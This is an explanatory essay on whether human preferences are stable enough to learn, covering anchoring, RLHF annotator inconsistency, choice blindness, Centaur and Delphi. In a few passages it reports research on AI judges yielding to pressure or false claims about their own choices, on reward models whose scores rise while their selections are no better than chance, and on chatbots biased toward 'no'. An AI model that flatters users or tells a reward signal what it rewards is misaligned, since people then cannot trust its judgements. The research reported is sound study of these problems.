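This is a problem for measuring utility with gambles, as decision theorists do. The assistant could offer the woman a series of choices between the flat and a gamble, or ask her to name the chance of success at which the two would be equally good. In theory both methods give the same number, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's results suggest that the two methods could even rank her options differently.

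### Where the numbers come from

The social security number experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay for it. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered an average of $16.

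More than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines above the other. The random digits affected how much they would pay for everything but barely affected these rankings. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people can have arbitrary valuations and still respond sensibly to differences between options. An economist who saw only the sensible responses could mistake them for evidence of a fixed utility function.

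The size of the effect is in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis used the same procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The gap between $16 and $56 is therefore better treated as a possible result than a typical one.

Query theory is one explanation of how a question could influence the answer. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007), in *Aspects of Endowment*, proposed that people value something by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what is good about owning a mug and what is bad about it. The first question brings more thoughts to mind, and those thoughts make it harder to come up with answers to the second. Sellers think first about why they should keep the mug, which could explain why people usually ask more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy the same one.

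To test this, the researchers had people list their thoughts in order, and scored each list from 1, if all the thoughts in favour of the mug came first, to −1, if they all came last. Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both tended to start with the mug's good points, but buyers less strongly. When people had to consider the questions in the opposite order, the difference in price shrank or disappeared. If the theory is right, an assistant that asks the woman what worries her about living alone before asking what she likes about it may lower the value she puts on staying at home.

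### Answers without opinions

People can also answer a question when they have no view. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

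On one question, about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's answers drifted no further apart over four years than over two. If people had been changing their minds, the answers should have drifted further over the longer period. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and the rest were answering more or less at random, giving what researchers now call non-attitudes. If 30% of people had firm opinions and 70% tossed coins, 65%, or 13 in 20, would take the same side twice.

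Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that most people had stable opinions but vague questions measured them badly. If each person leaned to one side and gave that side's answer 77% of the time, about 65% would take the same side both times they were asked. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, supported Achen's view. They averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same subject, and the averages were much more stable than the single answers. A developer who collects one rating for each item doesn't have that kind of average for any individual annotator.

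### Can people discover what they prefer?

Plott, who had failed to make the preference reversals disappear, later became the best-known defender of stable preferences. In *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them. On this view, people act impulsively when they first try an unfamiliar task and become more consistent as they learn what their choices lead to. Most of the experiments above would then have tested people before they had discovered their preferences.

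Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, found that practice can reduce preference reversals. Someone who prefers a safe bet but puts a higher price on a long shot will buy the long shot at her high price, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that at the lower price she puts on it. Chu and Chu used such trades to take money from people who reversed their preferences, much as one could from a person with circular preferences. After people had lost money for a few rounds, the reversals largely disappeared.

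But a person who learns to stop losing money may have constructed a consistent ranking during the experiment and remembered it, rather than discovered a preference she already had. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. For some purposes the difference doesn't matter, because a machine could learn the practised ranking either way. The greater difficulty is that people can try a different brand of tea every week but rarely get to practise the decisions that matter most, such as whether to move into a nursing home.

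Some traits do seem stable without such training. Frey and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of their willingness to take risks, and tested 109 of them again six months later. People's descriptions of their own attitude to risk were fairly stable, but their behaviour in gambling tasks was much less so. This is some evidence that people have lasting tastes, though it suggests that gambles may not measure them well.

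Practice may also change how people understand a task. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-rated how subjective a set of texts was. Their second ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either annotator's did with her own first ratings. Some increase in agreement between them was to be expected, because the set included many texts on which they had strongly disagreed. Still, the two seem to have settled on a shared way of rating that neither had used at the start.

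### One person, three scores for "Hello"

Developers who use RLHF usually ask an annotator about each pair of answers only once, so they can't see whether she would choose the same one again. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of instability in two existing datasets. For the first, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100.

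Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 19.9% of the PRISM pairs and 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

The PRISM figure comes from 136 inconsistent pairs, but only 65 of them had identical answers. A person who scores two different answers differently may like one better. An appendix gives a PRISM rate of 54.9% for a much wider pool of pairs, which seems to have the same problem on a larger scale.

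The strongest evidence is in 44 cases where a person rated the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person wrote "Hello", received a friendly greeting and an offer of help, and scored that exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by their likely cause:

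| Likely cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no plausible basis for a preference | 25 | 57% |
| Constructed preference: several reasonable ways to judge the answer | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact: the person seems to have misread the answer or the task | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% |

The researchers put all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk into the first category. They regard this as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but they had used the type of content to assign cases to categories. They also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same from outside. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, the table does not show how many people scored a repeated answer the same way twice.

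Even the different scores for "Hello" could have come from a person whose standards stayed the same. In PRISM, people often saw answers from up to four models side by side. That person might give a plain greeting 100 beside three broken answers and 10 beside three charming ones. That would still be evidence against a fixed score for each answer.

The 35.7% for PluriHarms comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the two requests differ in meaning. In one pair, for example, the first request is for ways to win the trust of children under 12, and the second is about teenagers. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find the first more harmful. Across the four pairs, raters scored the request expected to be more harmful over 15 points higher in about 106 cases. Those cases make up over 40% of the 240 gaps behind the 35.7%.

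The other three pairs make a fairer test, because the researchers judged that both requests in each pair asked for the same thing. In 70.8% of 281 comparisons, the two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But the average scores for those requests were 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group also saw a difference. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Some of the similar pairs may therefore be two versions of one original, which the model wrote to differ in harm.

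A gap of 15 points may also be too small to mean much. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, which also used a 100-point scale, ratings often shifted when annotators rated texts a second time, even for texts they had at first agreed on. Most of those shifts were within 25 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the labels that developers use. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random groups of the same person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median of this measure, drew panels of five, and took each panel's majority verdict on whether a request was harmful. In the main text, they report that removing the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, they report 17 flips, which is 11% of the 150 requests, and another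 11 flips when only the less consistent annotators vote. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts.

The consistency measure is also open to question, because each theme contains both mild and serious requests. An annotator who distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a dangerous one will look less consistent than one who rates every request about self-harm at 90. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent ones would make a model trained on the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues list whether this would improve a reward model as an open question.

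The study shows that some people give very different scores to the same thing, but we can't tell from the datasets how common this is. To find out, the study proposes repeating some of the items. If developers repeated 5% of them, they would pay about 5% more and learn how often each annotator agrees with herself.

### Swapping people's choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested annotators more directly, using a method from research on choice blindness. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for another. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the one they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many explained in detail why they liked a face they had rejected.

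Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to choose the better AI answer in 20 pairs. After some choices, Wu showed the person one answer on a new page and asked why they had selected it. Four times per person, this was the answer they had rejected. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to Venus as the morning star. When she was then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, she praised it as specific and accurate.

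The experiment tested whether people recognise their choices, so it doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Annotation systems normally record the original click, and nobody swaps it afterwards. Participants who accepted a swapped answer may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, or assumed that the website had made a mistake and carried on. The page also showed one answer without its label, so they couldn't compare the two again.

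Their explanations suggest that many people remembered more than they reported. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, even though the page showed the other one. In 42, it matched the swapped answer. Another 71 explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match either. The 69 matches with the original answer are hard to explain if people had no memory of their choice. AI models sorted the explanations, and Wu notes that having humans check a sample would make the sorting more reliable.

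The 42 cases are better evidence that people construct preferences, because these people found reasons for a preference they had not expressed. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people who defended a rejected face after a swap tended to choose it later, and in which reversing people's answers on a political survey shifted how they intended to vote. People seem to learn what they prefer partly by looking at what they appear to have chosen.

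But annotators who failed to notice a swap may still have had a preference. A diner who prefers leek soup might not notice that the waiter has brought potato soup by mistake, and still order leek next time. To find out whether the annotators had preferences, Wu would have needed to show them the same pairs again later and check whether they made the same choices. Wu leaves this for future work.

### AI judges and scrambled labels

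Some developers use language models as judges in place of human annotators. Wu gave 15 models 200 pairs of answers, asked each model to choose one answer from each pair and explain the choice, and then calmly told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

A model can spot this mistake by rereading its earlier reply, which is still in the conversation. When Wu limited the first reply to a choice without reasons, four models became much easier to mislead. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the mistakes to accepting 51.7%. Six of the 15 models still detected nearly every mistake. Pressure was more effective than false information at changing models' answers. When the experimenter reported the model's choice correctly but said that the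 other answer was much better and that it should reconsider, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. All 15 models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date, but the results show that replacing people with models does not guarantee stable judgements.

In the third experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 human comparisons after swapping some of the labels at random. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved a small model's reward margin, the average difference in score between the preferred and the rejected answer. For a larger model, it took about 33%. Accuracy, the usual check, was much less sensitive. The small model ranked answers correctly 0.9 percentage points less often with 10% of labels swapped, and 4.5 points less often with 30% swapped.

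Halving the margin can leave the ranking unchanged. If 75% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, A leads by 1.10 points, the same lead tea had over coffee. Swapping 30% of the labels at random reduces A's share to 60% and its lead to 0.41, but A still wins. A smaller margin is the right response to less reliable data. Real training sets are finite, however, and with 30% of labels swapped, the small model reversed its ranking on about 20% of the test pairs.

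It also matters which labels are wrong. In two further tests, Wu swapped 30% of the labels. Most of the reward signal survived when the swaps affected the clearest comparisons, but almost none did when they affected the closest ones. This is worrying because human labels are probably least stable for close comparisons.

In a final test, Wu used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, because such labels contain no information. But the scores it gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

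### Is inconsistency just a weak preference?

Someone could accept most of this evidence and still keep the utility function by treating inconsistent answers as noise, like the 25 coffees in the woman's log. In a random-utility model, which adds noise to fixed utilities, a person who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A. Achen's account of Converse's interviews similarly adds noise to fixed attitudes.

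Data from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fit this reply. The researchers asked people to compare AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the pairs. They made the same choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, compared with 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Stronger preferences should be more stable if the random-utility model is right, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

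The 68% has more than one interpretation, as Converse's 13 in 20 did. If each person picks her favoured answer 80% of the time, the probability of choosing the same one twice is:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

But the figure would be the same if people had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest:

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

A third session would not distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that people would choose the same answer all three times in 52% of pairs. The predictions first differ with a fourth session, at 41% and 44%, and a researcher would need thousands of pairs to measure such a small gap reliably.

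For training a reward model, it may not matter which account is right. Random choices split evenly in the long run, so they shrink the difference between two answers without reversing it. With enough annotators, the real preferences still show. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people feel about advertisements in AI answers, repeatedly divided its human ratings into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 with the advertisements labelled and 0.966 without labels. Individual inconsistency therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning what a group prefers on average when asked a particular question.

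The reply fails when the noise pushes everyone in the same direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students mostly favoured the safe bet when choosing and the long shot when naming a price. With data from 10,000 more students, a machine trained on choices would infer with near certainty that people prefer the safe bet, and one trained on prices would infer the opposite just as firmly. If either machine's data were split in half, the two halves would agree closely, because both came from the same question.

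Ghafouri and colleagues accept that better noise models could include effects like these. A statistician could ask the same question in several ways and estimate how much each wording shifts the answers. But the data would not show which wording elicits people's real preferences, or whether the truth lies somewhere in between. The modeller has to assume, for example, that choices are a better guide than prices, or that people think more clearly after practice. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. If the person had no preference before anyone asked, the result depends even more on the assumption, because there is no earlier preference to recover.

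### Which preferences are stable

The evidence for fixed preferences is strongest in simple comparisons where one option is obviously better, such as a good wine and an ordinary one. People's judgements also agree more when the question is narrow. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. Two people's ratings were within a point of each other in 84.1% of comparisons when they judged form, and in 78.1% when they judged overall similarity. An overall judgement leaves each person to decide what matters, as does asking annotators which answer is more helpful.

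Strong feelings and familiarity seem to help too. People in the choice-blindness experiments noticed between a third and a half of the swaps involving their own moral attitudes, a far higher share than for strangers' faces or unfamiliar AI text. Moral views can still be hard to measure. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which asked people the same questions ten times in two weeks about who should receive a kidney, warns that unstable answers could misalign AI tools trained on them.

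People's answers are least stable when a question gives them nothing to care about, such as how many points a greeting deserves, or asks for an exact number they have never needed. Their ratings are also unstable when they could reasonably judge a reply in several ways. In one PRISM conversation, someone in Geneva said their elderly parents had started falling. The model replied kindly and suggested contacting their local Area Agency on Aging, which is an American institution. An annotator could score that reply highly for its kindness and, a week later, give it a low score because it was no use in Switzerland.

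This suggests that if the woman has had help with both washing and shopping, and keeps saying she minds help with washing more, the assistant could rely on that. It should be less confident that the flat is worth 0.7 to her. That figure came from her answer to a question about a gamble she has never had to take, and she was probably working out the answer as she gave it.

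## Can a machine copy human judgement without a utility function?

The woman's behaviour is consistent with opposite reward functions, and she may form some of her preferences only when someone asks about them. An assistant could avoid both problems by learning to choose as she does, without inferring her utility function. In this approach, called imitation learning, developers collect examples of situations a person was in and the choices she made, then fit a policy that makes those choices as probable as possible. They don't have to work out what she was trying to achieve.

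Take the log of 100 hot drinks, 75 of them tea. If the policy gives tea the same probability p every time, the probability it gives to the whole log is:

p⁷⁵ × (1 − p)²⁵

This is highest when p is 0.75, so the fitted policy makes tea three times in four. If the policy also takes the time as an input, it will learn that she has coffee at eleven and tea at other times, and it will predict every cup. Larger systems work the same way, with a neural network in place of p and a long description of the situation in place of the time.

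The same policy describes a woman who chooses tea because she loves it, one who loves coffee but acts against her own preference, and one who chooses tea out of habit. A machine that imitates her therefore avoids the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it doesn't try to separate her aims from her errors.

The problem returns when the machine acts on what it has learned. A machine that copied her would behave exactly like one that maximised the degenerate reward function under which everything she does is right. Anyone who lets the machine make her coffee is therefore assuming that her behaviour is good enough to repeat. If the eleven o'clock coffee is an office habit she no longer enjoys, the machine will keep making it.

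A copy may also behave senselessly in an unfamiliar situation, as the simulated ant did when it lost the use of two legs. Small errors can lead it into such situations. If the assistant decides differently from her 1% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of matching her for 100 decisions in a row. After the first mismatch, it may face a situation she would never have got into, where her records will be of little help.

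A more basic difficulty with copying her actions is that she has never planned anyone's care, so the assistant would have to copy her judgements instead, such as which plans she approves of. It could match her verdicts or try to match how she reaches them. Suppose she and a friend both say they would choose the flat near her son. The friend likes that it has no stairs, while she wants her son to be able to visit. A machine that had learned only their verdicts would treat them alike, so it could not predict that only she would be likely to change her mind if her son took a job in Canada.

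### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested imitation by training a language model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments in ordinary English, including gambles, memory tests and slot-machine games, along with what each participant saw and did. The data contained 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people.

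The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They added new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained only those. They scored the model only on the words that recorded a human choice, so training didn't reward it for predicting the instructions.

For the first test, they held back a tenth of the participants' data from training. They took the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made, dropped the minus sign and averaged the results, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of e^−0.44, or 64%. Specialist models, designed by psychologists for particular kinds of experiment, scored 0.56, equivalent to 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

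The researchers then tried experiments that differed from the training data. In one, a story about magic carpets replaced a story about spaceships. Another used three slot machines, whereas the games in the training data had either two or more than three. A third used logic questions, a subject they had kept out of the training data. The table converts the scores into probabilities in the same way.

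| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar experiment, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | None available |

So imitation can carry over to some cases outside the training data, unlike the ant's behaviour. But the magic carpets and the third slot machine are only mild changes. Psychologists also tell the people in their experiments what their options are and what they can win, while the woman has to decide without being told either.

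### Predicting a person and standing in for one

When Centaur makes these predictions, it is given all of the participant's choices so far. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, argue that this is much easier than behaving like a person without that record. If someone plays one of two slot machines until it stops paying, then switches to the other, a model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only at the switch. But the same model would never switch if it played by itself.

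Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game 32 times, feeding its own choices back to it. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns the odds swapped. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly to the better machine. In some runs it never switched, and in others it wavered between the two as if at random. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less accurately but switched more convincingly. This test is weaker evidence about human behaviour than the other two, because the choices the models had to predict came from a simulated learner.

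One of those was a game in which people get either one free choice or six. People who have six tend to try the less familiar machine first, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialist model did, but when it played by itself, it didn't explore more in the longer game. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data, players must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur kept using old rules, and lost track of correct ones, much more often than people do.

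Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the one-or-six game by itself, and reported that it earned an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. Binz and colleagues compared total earnings and a statistical estimate of how much each player valued information, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players picked the better machine as the game went on. A copy can therefore match people on one measure of their behaviour but not on another, and its developers may not know in advance which measure matters.

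How long the assistant works alone matters a lot. If it proposes one change a week and the woman says yes or no, it always has her real answers to go on. But if her son leaves it to run the house for a month, it will increasingly build on its own guesses.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that people were following. They removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it did best, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, it still did better than those models on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, and Centaur continued to predict human choices instead of answering "J".

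Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat their last choice. The version with the false instruction is the least convincing part of their case. The text after the instruction showed people pressing other keys, so anyone trying to predict their choices would have ignored the instruction too. The version with only the choices is more troubling, because nothing in it indicates what any choice was for. But Centaur predicted best with the full text, so it was making some use of the context. One outside researcher told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme, but Liu and Ding had "done enough to shift the burden of proof".

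### The same answers by another route

Binz and colleagues hope that Centaur will contribute to a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that producing the same outputs as people is no evidence of using the same process. Similarly, studying how an aeroplane flies would teach you little about how a bird does.

One study examined a game in which players choose one of two rockets and then one of two aliens, who may have treasure. Each rocket goes to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. A player who finds treasure could choose the same rocket again. A player who understands the game will notice if that rocket went to the other planet, and will then try the other rocket, which is more likely to return to the planet where they found the treasure. Most accounts of how people play combine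 the two strategies.

Da Pelo and colleagues used research on human learning to draw up a checklist of what a player needs. It should adjust its estimates after each result, plan by combining the chance of reaching each planet with what is there, and remember its first choice until the outcome is known. Its memory should be limited to three or four items, as a person's is. By their count, Centaur meets only the requirement to remember, which carries a sixth of the total weight. They mark Centaur down on learning because its parameters don't change during the game, but it reads a growing record of results and can change its answers accordingly. Whether that counts as learning from feedback depends on how strictly one reads the checklist.

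They also gave five general language models some background about the game's rewards, without training them on human choices. Some of these models predicted people about as well as Centaur did. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is rough. They took Centaur's probabilities directly from the model, but estimated the other models' probabilities by asking each one the same question 150 times, on a setting meant to produce almost the same answer every time.

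Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without copying the process it simulates. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well without modelling how they fold. Centaur has begun to be useful in a similar way. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro designed experiments and developed theories about how people choose. Centaur supplied 25 simulated participants for each experiment. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that theories built from simulated data can generalise to humans. This result is encouraging, but the job is much less demanding than standing in for someone, because each theory was still checked against real people's choices.

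### Copying moral verdicts

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model trained on people's moral verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes its training data as 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, drawn from five existing collections. On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched people's verdicts 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading language model.

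Delphi could account for small changes in wording. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child OK, and killing one to please a child wrong. It also called throwing a ball OK, throwing a metal ball dangerous, and throwing a meatball rude, a case that a list of rules would have had trouble handling.

Members of the public then sent it what eventually came to more than four million queries. Visitors soon got it to make racist and sexist statements, and even to approve of genocide, according to the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, and within days the website added a disclaimer. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15 million as okay and $15 billion as wasteful. When Nautilus, a science magazine, questioned it, Delphi judged becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements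 in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi's own developers found it had trouble with illegal acts and could treat being in a hurry as an excuse for running a red light.

Delphi could score 92.8% and still misjudge the Christmas presents because the test examples came from the same collections as the training data, and few people would have written in to ask whether $15 million was too much for presents. A person who had never considered that question could work out that the amount was absurd from what presents are for and what else the money could buy. Some of Delphi's easier verdicts are also weak evidence of moral judgement. It preferred running over one person to save four over running over four to save one, and *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) suggests that this may be a fair test of common sense.

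Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people judge to be right and doesn't claim to say what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that it is really "an inconsistent model of normative ethics", and that averaging the verdicts of many individuals leads to contradictions. Suppose that a machine learns from three people who know the woman, and takes the majority view on each question:

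| | Is she in danger at home? | Should anyone in danger at home move? | Should she move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her son | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her oldest friend | Yes | No | No |
| Her neighbour | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent, even though each of the three is consistent. A machine trained on these verdicts would output that she is in danger, that people in danger should move, and that she should stay where she is.

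Jiang and colleagues knew that verdicts were only part of the job. They took their approach from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics has to work from both judgements and principles. People start with their judgements about particular cases and look for principles that fit them. When the two conflict, they sometimes change the principle and sometimes decide that the judgement was wrong. Delphi works only from the judgements, so it can learn what people said about a case, but not that they would take it back after seeing what it implied.

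Modern chatbots are trained on far more moral argument than Delphi was, but their moral judgements can still differ from people's. For *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. Where breaking a moral rule would do more good than harm, they were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing.

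In a second study, most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when the son asks whether his mother should move and when he asks whether she should stay. The researchers found the same biases with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. When they compared versions of a model before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot, the biases seemed to come from that training. Newer models may do better or worse, but a chatbot's moral advice is evidently not just an average of what people have written, because its developers have changed it, sometimes in ways they probably didn't intend.

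### Choosing who gets a kidney

Kidney allocation is a good test of copying human verdicts, because people have to decide who comes first. Many patients have a relative who would give them a kidney but is not a match. In a kidney exchange, two or more of these patient-donor pairs swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but often several sets are equally large, so it needs a way to choose between them.

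In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman and colleagues proposed that the public should decide how much priority each kind of patient gets. They first asked people which facts about a patient ought to count. Then they described patients who differed in three ways: age (30 or 70), drinking (one alcoholic drink a month or five a day), and other major health problems (none or skin cancer in remission). That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and for each pair people said who should get the kidney. The researchers turned the answers into a weight for each kind of patient with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to train reward models.

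In simulations, using the weights changed which patients received kidneys. The order in which the weights ranked patients mattered, but their exact sizes made little difference. This helps a system that learns values, because people's rankings seem to be more stable than the numbers they give. Rankings are enough here because the designers kept the weights out of the larger decision of whether to save more lives or to save the patients people favoured.

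The weights assume that people answer consistently. But in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same kidney questions repeatedly, and people changed their answers to the controversial ones about 10% to 18% of the time. They changed them more often when they found the decision hard or took longer over it. No copy could predict all of those answers, however closely it modelled the person, and it would be least reliable in the difficult cases, where people would most like advice.

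For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people about how they made moral decisions about patients. Participants differed in their methods and in how they weighed the same facts. Some used rules of thumb to simplify the decision. People changed their minds, and some had little confidence in an answer because they felt they knew too little about the patients.

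Two different methods of judgement could produce the same data. Suppose one person gives points for youth and takes points off for drinking, while another always chooses the younger patient and considers drinking only if their ages are equal. Both may choose a heavy drinker of 30 over a light drinker of 70. They could even agree about every pair in Freedman and colleagues' survey that differed only in age and drinking. But if the choice is between a heavy drinker of 49 and a light drinker of 50, the first person will probably choose the light drinker, while the second has to choose the heavy drinker. A machine that had fitted one set of weights to both people would get one of these choices wrong.

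Better questions would distinguish these two people, so more data can solve this problem. It is less clear what data would help with someone who says she doesn't know enough to choose. A survey that makes her pick a patient records a choice but omits her judgement that somebody should find out more.

### Inferring values from other values

If the assistant could learn why the woman values things, it might predict what she would say about something new. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from American law. Landowners traditionally owned everything above their land, to an indefinite height, so after the aeroplane was invented they could in theory have sued every airline that flew over their houses. Congress had declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this. The change did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. A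 machine that had learned only that landowners preferred unlimited ownership, and not why they preferred it, would have grounded the planes.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes a way to make such inferences. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the man or heard of his views on scorpions. He infers it from other things that the cousin surely cares about, such as his health. People value many things because they expect them to lead to something else they value, and a machine that knew some of these connections could work out the rest.

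He expresses this in a formula. The value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself plus its impact on other outcomes:

V(outcome) = r(outcome) + sum of its impacts on other outcomes

Each impact is the difference that the person expects the outcome to make. Suppose the assistant is considering a stair rail, which the woman has never had. It knows that she would give a bad fall a value of −10 and no fall a value of 0. She thinks she has a 10% chance of falling with the rail and a 30% chance without it, so the impact is:

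(0.1 × −10) − (0.3 × −10) = 2

If she finds the rail ugly, r might be −0.5, and the rail's total value to her would be 1.5. The assistant can predict that she will accept it, though she has never mentioned rails.

An ordinary utility function could also give the rail 1.5, but it would leave out why she values it. If she moved to a flat without stairs, that number would not change. De Font-Reaulx's model would drop the impact to zero and predict that she wouldn't want an ugly rail. He makes the same objection to inverse reinforcement learning. A machine that watches someone get a flu vaccination may infer that she finds vaccination rewarding and miss that she is trying to avoid flu.

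The method depends on knowing what she believes. If she thinks she fell because of her slippers, she will expect the rail to make no difference and refuse it. The assistant then has to decide whether to act on the value she gives the rail or on the value she would give it if she knew the real risk. De Font-Reaulx raises this problem with the example of a smoker who doesn't know that smoking is harmful, but doesn't resolve it.

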